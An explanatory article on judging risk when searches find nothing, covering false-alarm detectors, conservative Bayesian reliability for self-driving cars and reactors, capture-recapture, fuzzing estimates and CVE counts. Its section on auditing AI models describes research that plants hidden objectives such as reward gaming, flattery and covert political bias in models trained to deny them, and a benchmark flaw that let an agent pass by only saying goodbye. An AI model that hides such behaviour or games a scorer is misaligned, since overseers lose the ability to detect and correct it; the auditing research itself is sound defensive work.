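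That calculation assumes the computer is working correctly. A memory error can flip one bit in the program and make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate that the chance of this is about 2.6 in ten trillion for a program that has been in ordinary memory for a month. That is more than a trillion trillion times the risk that the 64 rounds are meant to leave. Running more than about 21 rounds therefore hardly reduces the overall risk, but using error-correcting memory does reduce it.

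### When more silence lowers confidence

So far, additional tests without an alarm have been at worst useless, but they can do harm if a working detector would sometimes raise an alarm even when nothing was wrong.

A working detector may also raise false alarms, say in 0.2% of trials. With the same 5% chance of a blind detector, even chance of a defect and 1% failure rate, the probability of *n* trials without an alarm is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.998ⁿ if the thing tested is safe, and 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.998 × 0.99)ⁿ if it is defective.

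| Silent trials | Chance of a defect | Chance that the detector is blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 100 | 29% | 9% |
| 300 | 12% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 49% | 98% |

The chance of a defect is lowest, at 10.8%, after about 390 trials without an alarm. Beyond that, the lack of false alarms becomes suspicious. A working detector would have raised about six false alarms in 3,000 trials, so if there were no alarms at all, the detector almost certainly isn't working, and the tester has learned almost nothing about whether there is a defect. The chance of a defect never goes above 50%, though, so the lack of alarms isn't evidence of a defect either.

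Gunn and colleagues found the same pattern in police line-ups. In the experiments they used, people watched a staged crime and then tried to pick out the culprit. Witnesses picked a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and Gunn and colleagues estimated that they would pick an innocent one 13% of the time. They then assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

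If a suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty beforehand, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to 94%. A fourth who agrees lowers it, and with thirteen it falls to about 52%. It never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten who agree are still weaker evidence than three.

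This calculation helps make sense of a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court. Most capital cases came before 23 judges, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. Gunn and colleagues think the rule had a sound statistical basis, but they concede that judges talk to one another, so their votes aren't independent. Their line-up model also assumes that bias, when present, affects every witness and makes identifications worthless. If witnesses at a biased line-up were still slightly more likely to pick a guilty suspect, confidence in the suspect's guilt would fall at first and then slowly rise again as more of them agreed.

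### Assuming the worst

Testers rarely know a figure like the 5% in these examples, and the contrast-agent case shows the danger of making up a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for people who can defend only part of a prior. For example, an assessor might say only, "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this target." Among the many priors that fit that statement, the method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test, called the least favourable prior.

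Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a fatal event to show that its cars are at least as safe. Suppose the company aimed to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, and an assessor was 90% sure before any road tests that it had succeeded. The least favourable prior puts that 90% exactly at the company's target, the worst rate that would still count as success. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where an unacceptable car would have the best chance of passing the test.

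An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are safe enough starts with odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds only have to roughly double, which takes 69 million clean miles. An assessor who is only 10% sure beforehand starts with odds of 1 to 9. Those odds have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million clean miles.

The method requires 206 million fewer miles than the rule of three entirely because of the assessor's confidence before the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could be based on simple backup systems that engineers can verify, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. If the confidence is misplaced, the result is unreliable. The method also can't support any claim stronger than the original target, however many miles the cars drive.

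Clean miles also count for less in a new place or with a new version of the software. Suppose the cars have driven their 69 million miles in one city, and the company wants to make the same claim about another. If the assessor is 99% sure that the cars are no less safe there, the company needs 19 million more clean miles in the new city. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million. Beyond some point, driving more clean miles in the first city increases the number needed in the second, because such a long record suggests that the cars are nearly perfect in the first city, and they could easily be less safe elsewhere.

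Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a conservative prior is the worst case only for a particular claim, set of results and statistical model. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it for a different claim can give overly optimistic results.

### Tests that succeed together

All these mileage figures depend on the assumption that the outcome of one mile is statistically independent of the outcome of the next. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined what happens if the assessor slightly doubts this assumption.

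Salako and Zhao's example is a system that protects a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The assessor wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands, a target that assessors used for a backup system at Sizewell B, a British power station. The model uses two numbers, the overall failure rate and the chance that one failure follows another. If these are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is higher, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. In the extreme case, the system passes every test or fails every test. A system with a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000 then has about a 99.99% chance of passing them all, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

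Salako and Zhao imagined three assessors who were 60%, 63% and 83% confident beforehand that the system met the target. Each also gave a 5% chance that successes cluster. As tests without a failure accumulated, their worst-case confidence at first rose almost as fast as if they had assumed independence, then rose more slowly, peaked and fell towards zero.

It falls because even a good system, however small its failure rate, is very unlikely to produce a long enough clean run if the tests are independent, but the bad system with clustered successes can produce a long clean run as easily as a short one. Its successes might cluster because the tests are all easy, or because the *test oracle*, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure, is missing failures.

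The figure near zero is the lowest confidence that fits what the assessor said beforehand, and the method picks the prior that produces it only after the results are in. It doesn't mean that a long clean run makes a reactor system probably unsafe. A reasonable assessor could be far more confident, but would need other evidence, such as a check of the oracle, to rule out the bad explanation.

The result also changes if the system might be perfect, because a perfect system can pass any number of tests. In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao show that clean tests then don't undermine worst-case confidence, but that this confidence levels off short of certainty. If an assessor is 70% sure that the system has no faults and gives a 5% chance of clustering, Salako and Zhao's formula limits confidence to about 93%. As with a blind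 detector, running more of the same tests can't raise that limit.

### Why a failure can help

The follow-up also found that an assessor may eventually be able to justify more confidence after a few early failures than after none. A system that has failed once and succeeded many times can't be one that passes every test or fails every test, which rules out the worst explanation for the successes. As successes accumulate, a low failure rate gradually becomes the most likely explanation.

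Gaining confidence this way takes many tests. Each failure greatly increases the number of clean tests the assessor needs, and failures in a row increase it further. If the assessor suspected clustering at least as strongly as they believed the system met its engineering target, a few isolated failures leave their worst-case confidence at zero, whatever the later results.

A false alarm can bring a similar benefit without a real failure. In the earlier example, 1,000 trials without an alarm left a 22% chance of a defect, mostly because the detector might not have worked. Suppose instead that one of those trials raised an alarm and a reliable investigation found nothing wrong. The alarm shows that the detector works, and the chance of a defect drops to about 1 in 23,000. But this assumes that a detector able to raise one alarm can detect every kind of failure, whereas a smoke alarm that goes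 off over burnt toast, for example, may still not detect carbon monoxide.

### Failure logs with missing details

The kind of failure also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor in a self-driving car that repeatedly decides whether to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. A coarse log records that it failed, but not which kind of failure it was.

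Ignoring the type of failure makes no difference to worst-case confidence until the monitor first fails, when it can make an enormous difference. In the paper's example, an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor fails less than about once in ten billion decisions, and clean operation then raises the assessor's confidence in a chosen bound to 95%. The monitor fails after roughly 900 billion clean decisions. If the assessor ignores the type of failure, about ten billion more clean decisions seem enough to restore that confidence. If the assessor takes the type into account, it takes about ten trillion, a thousand times as many.

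The gap arises because nearly all of a good monitor's rare mistakes might be of one kind, such as needless interventions. A missed danger would then be strong evidence that the monitor isn't good, and an entry that records only "one failure" omits that evidence. If it's possible, for all the assessor knows, that a good monitor would never make one of the two mistakes, no number of further clean decisions restores worst-case confidence after a failure.

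Salako and Muhammad chose these rates for illustration, but their remedy doesn't depend on them. If the log doesn't record the failures' types, the assessor can calculate the confidence for every possible combination of types and use the lowest result. A single unlabelled failure requires only two calculations.

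## Estimating how hard anyone has looked

All these calculations require a detection probability, *d*. The analysts looking for flight 447 could estimate one from the range of the ships' sensors and how beacons had fared in earlier crashes. Someone judging a program or an AI model seldom has such figures and has to estimate *d* from the search itself. Testers can plant defects and count how many are found, or compare what two teams found. They can also borrow methods that ecologists use to count animals they can't all see.

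### Planted defects

Suppose a tester hides 20 known defects in a program and asks a team to examine it. If the team finds 12 of them, *d* is about 0.6. If it also finds 30 real defects, those are probably about 60% of the real ones, so the program has about 50 and 20 are still undiscovered. If it finds no real defects, Bayes' rule with *d* = 0.6 lowers the probability that the program has a serious defect from 0.60 to 0.38.

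Twenty is a small sample, though. Finding 12 of 20 is compatible with any *d* from about 0.39 to 0.78, so the chance of a defect could be anywhere from 0.48 (at the lowest *d*) to 0.25 (at the highest). A team that finds all 20 has shown only that *d* is above roughly 0.86. It would have to find about 300 out of 300 to show that *d* is above 0.99, by the rule of three.

The idea of planting defects came from radar. Operators of SAGE, an American air-defence system, watched screens for hours waiting for rare events, so the system showed them artificial ones to keep them alert and measure their performance. In 1970 Gerald Weinberg suggested doing the same with programmers, mainly to train and motivate them. Harlan Mills of IBM then used planted defects to estimate how many real ones remained in a program.

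Mills's estimate is right only if real defects are as easy to find as planted ones. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) report that the software reliability researcher John Musa argued that planted defects are much easier to find. If the team is only half as likely to find a real defect as a planted one, *d* is 0.3 rather than 0.6, and the absence of reported defects lowers the chance that one exists only to 0.51.

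### Hidden behaviours in AI models

Researchers can plant a defect in a language model by training it to behave badly in a particular way and to deny it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of gaming its training rewards and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, which suggests a *d* of 0.75, but with so few teams the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.95. The same people also can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

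In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using an AI agent instead of people and 56 models instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, using four training recipes for each. The agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% using the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied texts for the examined model to continue.

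Success rates varied widely around these averages. In ordinary conversation the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded with 51.3% of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It succeeded with 22.2% of those that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger kind.

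An auditor could therefore report a *d* of a half or a fifth depending on the method used to plant the behaviours, and nobody knows which method produces behaviours most like accidental flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that accidental flaws may be harder to find, because the narrow training used to plant behaviours leaves clear traces inside a model. The agent also knew there was something to find. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

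An attempt to plant a behaviour can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check that only seven of 13 AuditBench models passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Counting an absent behaviour as a miss makes the estimate of *d* too low. If only 15 of the 20 planted defects in the earlier example had worked, finding 12 would mean a *d* of 0.8.

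### Planting defects in the checks

The same method can test a test oracle. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, applied it to τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The benchmark's oracle compares the database the agent leaves behind with the one a correct solution would produce, and checks the agent's replies for required text. Chen wrote eight checks meant to reveal a faulty oracle, then planted 21 defects in each of three oracles: the shop's, the airline's and one for an invented setting. The planted defect demonstrably changed the oracle's behavior in 57 of the 63 cases, and the checks caught 54 of those.

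All three misses involved the same defect, an oracle that suppresses its own error messages. One of the checks forces an error partway through scoring and tests whether the oracle cleans up and reports it. When the oracle suppressed the error, the check recorded "not applicable" instead of a violation. The check could not detect this defect because it needed the error that the defect suppressed. The average *d* of 95% obscures the fact that *d* was 0 for this defect, since it was 1 for most of the planted defects.

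Chen separately tested another defect, which none of the checks caught. The oracle accepted a required number if it appeared inside a longer one, so 1500 could pass for 150. Chen points out that these results apply only to the planted defects and give no detection rate for unknown ones.

At least one of the planted defects was realistic, because it copied a real flaw that users of the benchmark had already reported. To work out the right answer, the oracle carried out the correct solution in the database and never undid the changes. Chen's own software scored each run a second time after it had ended, so it compared the correct solution with itself. An agent that only said goodbye passed the database comparison. When Chen corrected the scores of 4,320 runs, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5% and the top agent dropped to third.

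### Comparing two teams

Team A finds 30 defects in a program. Team B, working separately, finds 24, including 12 (40%) of the 30 that team A found. If team B's 24 are also 40% of all the defects, the program has 60 in total. The two teams found 42 different defects between them, so 18 would remain unfound, and the teams' combined *d* would be 42/60, or 0.7.

Biologists call this *capture-recapture*. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. The formula is

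*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two catches and *m* is the number of animals in both. Mills's method is the same calculation with planted defects as the marked animals.

A variant by the statistician Douglas Chapman is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses it to count links in a computer-checked proof. It gives 58.6 for the two teams, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 42 to 75, so the teams may have found every defect or missed more than 30.

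The formula assumes that team B is as likely to find a defect that team A missed as one that team A found. This is rarely true, because some defects are easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 defects, 40 easy and 60 hard, and each team finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team finds 30, and on average 15 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. Together the teams have found 45 different defects. The formula estimates a total of 60, which implies that 15 remain, but 55 do.

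The teams in this example never spoke to each other, but they used similar methods, so the same defects were easy for both to find. If team B's methods had instead found 10% of the easy defects and 60% of the hard ones, it would have found 40, with only 6 in common with team A. The estimate would then be 200, twice the true number. The estimate is too low when teams have similar strengths and too high when they have opposite strengths. Overestimating is the safer error for anyone deciding whether to keep looking.

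Mistakes in matching the lists also distort the estimated total. If the two teams describe one defect so differently that nobody realises it is the same, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Ecologists get the same effect from errors in genetic samples, which create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. Treating two different defects as one lowers the estimate.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of capture-recapture on requirements documents whose number of defects was known, including one for a cash machine that contained 29. Software professionals at NASA had inspected the documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough to rely on. For four or more, Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture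 in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates how many defects remain, and tried to correct this by sorting defects into groups before estimating. A later review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations favoured the version that Briand and colleagues recommend, but that it had been used too little in practice.

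A recent experiment shows that two similar detectors can badly underestimate how much they missed. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used three records to try to count the actions by AI agents that were missing from the logs. Two were activity logs, which passed through separate relays that Theodoro shut down at the same moment. The third was the final state of the system the agents had been working on. When Theodoro compared the logs with the final state, Chapman's formula gave a 95% interval containing the true number of actions in 250 of 277 runs, and a version designed for such outages did so in 269. With the two logs alone, the interval from Chapman's formula contained the true number in only 10 runs. The logs had lost the same actions, so the remaining actions matched well and little seemed to be missing.

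Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and all the runs used one set-up, so the results from the 269 runs may make the method look better than it is. The failure with two logs is far too large for that to matter. There was also no sign of such failures in the results. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of intervals containing the true number fell to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider than before.

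AI code reviewers raise the same problem. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, scans its code with several models because a single model tends to examine it the same way each time. Two scans by one model are therefore more like Theodoro's two logs than two independent teams, so a large overlap in the flaws they find is weak evidence that few remain undiscovered.

### Counting what turned up only once

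A single team can estimate how likely it is to see a new kind of behaviour from the number of kinds it has seen only once. Suppose testers run an AI model 2,000 times, sort its responses into kinds of behaviour, and find that eight kinds appear exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next run will show a new kind at 8/2,000, or 0.4%.

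We can see why by picking one of the 2,000 runs at random and pretending that it came last. It would have shown something new only if its behaviour appeared in none of the other 1,999, which is true of eight runs. The estimate needs no assumption about how many kinds of behaviour there are, but it does assume that the next run resembles the earlier ones. It also depends on how finely the testers sort behaviours. If they lump every rude answer together, fewer kinds will appear only once.

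*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to fuzzing, which tests software with masses of generated inputs, by treating each path that an input takes through the code as a species. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library used in many browsers, and the library never crashed.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
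| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in ten million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The last row, which the fuzzer normally displays, might have misled someone into stopping after 12 hours, when new paths were still turning up about every minute and a half, and continuing after 24, when they were about ten times rarer. A *discovery curve*, which plots the number of different things found against the effort spent, is steadier but can also mislead. Ten minutes into the test, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the library's statements. Extrapolating the curve predicted 71.7% after fifteen minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. The fuzzer builds new inputs from old ones that reached something new, so one lucky input can lead it to a large part of a program.

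Böhme also estimated the total number of paths the fuzzer could reach by adding *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number already found, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. The estimate was about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the first estimate was probably much too high and the second was certainly too low. Such totals are generally hard to check because, as *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) points out, nobody can work out from a real program's code exactly how much of it is reachable.

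The Good-Turing estimate is still useful when the program never crashes. The first input to cause a crash would also take a new path, so the chance of a crash on the next input can't be higher than the chance of a new path. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the estimate as an upper bound for this reason. But if the inputs are independent and somebody would notice every crash, the rule of three gives a tighter upper bound from the same test. After 124.8 million inputs, it is about 2 in a hundred million, compared with 80 in a hundred million for the Good-Turing estimate. Counting paths also shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new parts of the program, which a count of zero crashes can't do.

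Both bounds apply only to inputs that this fuzzer could generate from its starting files. If the automated tests could never have produced the unusual input that would have revealed the flaw in FFmpeg, the bounds don't cover that input. They also describe inputs chosen by the fuzzer, whereas an attacker will look for an input that triggers a flaw.

### Going back to the same place

Ecologists often want to know how many ponds contain a species of frog, but a pond where nobody has heard one may still have some. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) shows how to estimate the number of ponds with frogs from repeated visits. If people hear the frog at some ponds on some visits but not on others, ecologists can use those records to estimate how often people miss it when it is there.

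Suppose observers visit 100 ponds twice to listen for a species of frog. They hear it on both visits at 8 ponds, on one visit at 24 and on neither at 68. That makes 40 detections, 16 of them at ponds where they also heard the frog on the other visit. So the chance of hearing a frog that is present is 16/40, or 0.4, on each visit, and the chance of missing it twice is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The 32 ponds where observers heard the frog are therefore 64% of the ponds that have it, which puts the total at about 50. That total includes 18 of the 68 silent ponds, so each silent pond has a 26% chance of having frogs.

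In general, if *ψ* is the share of ponds with the species and *p* is the chance of detecting it on one visit, the probability of silence on all of *T* visits is

*ψ*(1 − *p*)ᵀ + (1 − *ψ*)

This is the denominator of Bayes' rule for a silent record, where the prior is *ψ* and *d* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ. Both can be estimated from repeated visits, so nobody has to guess the prior.

MacKenzie and colleagues tried the method on records from volunteers who listened for frogs and toads at wetlands in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%, and the method estimated that toads were present at roughly 49%, with a standard error of 13 percentage points. The volunteers heard spring peepers at 83% of sites, and the estimate was 85%.

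The method assumes that the species doesn't arrive or leave between visits and that nobody reports it by mistake. It also works badly when detection is unlikely. In simulations, five visits were enough if each had at least a 0.3 chance of detecting the species, but with two visits the chance had to be at least 0.5. Below that, the estimated share of occupied sites was sometimes close to 100%, because a common species that is hard to hear produces nearly the same records as a rare one that is easy to hear.

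Software testers could use the same method by auditing several products repeatedly for one kind of flaw, with products in place of ponds and audits in place of visits. The main danger is that a product in which no audit finds the flaw may be harder to test than the others. In the same way, a pond with two frogs is quieter than a pond with two hundred, so the average *d* (the chance of detecting frogs on one visit) from the noisy ponds is too high for the quiet one.

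### Indirect signs

Often nobody has planted anything or kept separate lists, and the only evidence about scrutiny is indirect.

| Sign of scrutiny | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Testers spent many hours | They may have repeated the same easy tests |
| Testers were skilled and independent | They may share tools, training or an employer |
| Tests covered most of the code or uses | Running a line of code doesn't try every input |
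| Many people use the product | Users may not notice a failure or know where to report it |
| Finders can earn a reward | The rules may exclude the most serious problems |
| People report trivial bugs | They may be unable to recognise serious ones |

The kind of testing can matter more than the number of hours, though hours are easy to count. In Chen's study, a basic set of checks caught 34 of the 57 planted defects, and the full set caught 54 in 1.7 to 1.8 times as long. Running the basic set twice would have taken longer than running the full set once, and would presumably have caught no more than 34. Having better tools doesn't prove that the testing was better either. The agent never used a text-completion tool in two thirds of the AuditBench attempts where it had one. Another tool, meant to make the models more honest, lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because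 models then reported faults they didn't have.

The number of users is by itself a weak sign of how closely anyone has examined a piece of software, because most users never read the code. The programmer Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" refers to people who test and develop software, and the software engineer Robert Glass has called even that a fallacy because it lacks evidence.

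Trivial bug reports and false alarms both show that the channel for reporting problems works. A sudden increase in reports can reflect more scrutiny rather than worse software. For example, according to Willison (2026), a flurry of problems reported with the help of AI delayed version 19 of the database PostgreSQL by two months.

Managers sometimes judge an inspection by whether it found a normal number of defects. Briand and colleagues note that a low number can mean either a good document or a poor inspection. They also warn that inspectors who are given a minimum number will be tempted to stop once they reach it.

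One way to turn such signs into a number is to look at similar products whose defects have since come to light. If 50 serious defects eventually surfaced in comparable libraries, 20 of them within three years, then *d* after three years is at most about 0.4, since the 50 don't include defects that are still hidden.

### When nothing at all has been found

Capture-recapture fails if neither team finds any defects. The basic formula becomes zero divided by zero. Chapman's version gives (1 × 1)/1 − 1 = 0, which looks like an estimate of no defects, but two teams that never opened the program would get the same result. The Good-Turing estimate is also uninformative if testers count only failures, since it is zero whether they saw no failures in two runs or in two million. It is still usable if they count all kinds of behaviour, but then it gives only an upper bound on the chance that the next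 run shows a new kind of failure.

Repeated visits can help show whether the species is absent from a site where nobody has detected it, if observers have detected it at similar sites. This doesn't work when nobody has detected the species anywhere, because the records fit equally well with a species that is absent and one that observers never notice.

Of these methods, only planting defects measures *d* directly when the testers have found no real defects. It works best with several kinds of defect, including some that resemble past failures, and a separate *d* for each kind, because an average could hide a blind spot like the one in Chen's checks. Someone also has to confirm that each planted defect works and remove it afterwards.

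But planting defects only works while the search is going on. If a library's catalogue page is blank, a developer can't go back and plant defects to test whoever might have reviewed the library over the past ten years. The developer has to rely instead on comparisons with similar libraries and on indirect signs.

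## Clean vulnerability records in software libraries

A developer choosing between a library with fourteen CVEs and one with none can start by finding out how vulnerabilities get listed as CVEs.

### How a flaw becomes a CVE

Someone who finds a flaw in a library usually tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to publish the details after 90 days or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch. At some point a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns the flaw a CVE number. The CNA is typically the vendor of the affected product or a security research organisation, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset of CVE records. The vendor responsible for a flaw therefore often decides whether the public record will include it.

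CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) apply very different standards. The Linux kernel's developers became a CNA in February 2024. *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (jericho, 2026) reports that they treat any bug as a possible security bug and accept that some of their CVEs won't be real vulnerabilities. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a kernel maintainer who posts as gregkh, counted 2,308 CVEs for Linux in the first half of 2026 and 284 for Apple. He hoped other vendors would start reporting all their flaws, "not just the ones that they feel like submitting". He isn't a neutral source, but because reporting standards differ so much, the figures don't show that Linux is eight times as dangerous as Apple's products.

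Many flaws never appear in vulnerability records, even though nobody is trying to hide them. Maintainers may fix a flaw in an ordinary update without publishing an advisory. Anthropic (2026), which has reported thousands of flaws to open-source projects, notes that some maintainers did this and leaves the decision to them. Such a fix protects users who install every update, but not those who wait for a security notice.

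An abandoned project may have nobody to read a vulnerability report or write an advisory. A researcher can still request a CVE identifier from a CVE Numbering Authority, but has little reason to spend a week examining code that nobody will fix.

Other flaws are recorded with a CVE number and little else. NIST, the US standards agency, adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database. It has fallen far behind, and Resilient Cyber's *The receipts are in* reports that NIST moved about 29,000 waiting CVEs into a category called "Not Scheduled". A program that relies on NIST's product lists may therefore fail to connect these flaws with the libraries they affect.

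The speed of publication also depends on staffing. A dip in the monthly count is often due to staff illness or holidays, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

### What "0 vulnerabilities" means

Most developers run a scanner and never open the catalogue themselves. The scanner that comes with npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, may print "found 0 vulnerabilities".

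A scanner of this kind reads the list of packages in a project, with their version numbers, and looks each one up in a database of advisories. It doesn't examine the libraries' code. A clean result therefore means that the database listed no vulnerability that day for any package version the scanner recognised. The scanner can miss a vulnerability if a programmer copied part of a library into the project by hand, since the library may not be on the list of packages, or if an advisory names the wrong versions.

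A scanner that uses only CVEs also misses malicious packages, because those generally don't get CVEs. *State of Vulnerabilities 2026*, a report by the security software vendor Mondoo, counts 192,742 malicious packages in 2025, four times the number of CVEs published that year. Some scanners check separate lists of malicious packages.

A developer can test a scanner by adding an old library version with a well-known CVE to a test project. If no warning appears, the scanner may be unable to detect even known flaws. But a warning shows only that the scanner can read its database. The scanner can still miss flaws that nobody has entered there.

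### Fourteen CVEs or none

A library of any size probably has several defects, so the developer needs to estimate how many remain in each library. The estimate depends on what similar libraries are like, on *d*, and on *k*, the number of defects found so far.

Suppose libraries like these have ten serious defects on average, though some have many more and some hardly any. A *gamma distribution*, a standard curve for an unknown rate, can describe how the expected number of defects varies between libraries. With a shape of 2 and a rate parameter of 0.2, its mean is the shape divided by the rate parameter, or 10. A higher shape with the same mean would make the libraries more alike. The actual number of defects in each library varies randomly around its expected number.

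Suppose also that each defect has the same chance, *d*, of having come to light, and that the maintainers have fixed every one that did. Finding *k* defects changes the shape to 2 + *k* and the rate to 0.2 + *d*. The new mean is (2 + *k*)/(0.2 + *d*), and a share 1 − *d* of that is still undiscovered:

expected unfound defects = (1 − *d*)(2 + *k*)/(0.2 + *d*)

If reviewers have closely examined the library with fourteen CVEs, so that *d* is 0.9, its expected number of remaining defects is 0.1 × 16/1.1, or about 1.5. If hardly anyone has examined the library with no CVEs, so that *d* is 0.1, its expected number is 0.9 × 2/0.3, or 6. The first library has a 25% chance of having no defects left, compared with 6% for the second. The library with no CVEs is the better choice only if its *d* is above about 0.5.

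But the fourteen CVEs are reassuring only if the scrutiny was very good. If *d* for that library were 0.67, it would also have about 6 defects left, and at 0.5 it would have more than 11. If both libraries had the same scrutiny, the one with fourteen CVEs would always have eight times as many defects left as the one with none. A developer comparing two libraries that the same team audited in the same way should therefore prefer the one with fewer CVEs.

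The result also depends on the prior. The table keeps *d* at 0.9 for the library with fourteen CVEs. For the library with none, the third column uses a *d* of 0.1, and the last column gives the *d* it would need to be as good as the library with fourteen.

| What similar libraries are like | Left after 14 found | Left after none found | *d* the silent library needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 10, shape 2 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0.49 |
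| Mean 10, shape 10 (most have a similar number) | 1.3 | 8.2 | 0.78 |
| Mean 10, shape 0.5 (about a fifth have none) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.21 |
| Mean 10, shape 0.2 (nearly half have none) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| Mean 2, shape 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.41 |

The silent library compares best with the other if many libraries are perfect and a few are terrible, because the lack of reports then suggests that it may be one of the perfect ones. It also compares well if it is much smaller. If libraries of its size have only one serious defect on average, again with a shape of 2, it has about 0.9 defects left at a *d* of 0.1, and only 1 even if nobody has looked. A tiny library with no reported vulnerabilities can therefore be a better choice than a large one that experts have searched for years.

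The developer, or a coding agent choosing packages for the developer, may have no idea what *d* is for either library. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the first prior gives an expected 5 unfound defects for the library with fourteen CVEs, for the one with none, and for any other count. A long list is evidence both that the library had many defects and that people looked hard for them, and in this case the two effects cancel exactly.

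They don't cancel under every prior. With a shape of 1 and the same mean, the library with fourteen CVEs has about 7 vulnerabilities left and the library with none has about 3. With a shape of 3, the figures are about 4 and 6. So without any information about scrutiny, the CVE count is a poor guide to which library has more vulnerabilities left.

The formula also treats all defects as equally easy to find. The defects left after a thorough search are usually harder to find, so 1.5 is probably too low for the first library, although an attacker would have trouble finding them too. The fourteen fixes help only people who install them.

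### What happened when scrutiny rose

In 1999 Schneier complained about security libraries that nobody had evaluated. Finding flaws then required experts to read the code, and experts were scarce. They were still scarce in 2020, when GitHub estimated that vulnerabilities went undiscovered for more than four years on average. In 2026 AI models began to do much of this work, often on code that had hardly changed for years, so 2026 is a rough natural experiment in what happens to clean records when scrutiny increases.

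The number of CVEs in Epoch AI's dataset rose from 3,009 for November 2025 to 6,824 for May 2026 and 17,223 for November 2026. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Epoch AI's figures for those two months are 4,275 and 12,252, so both counts more than doubled.

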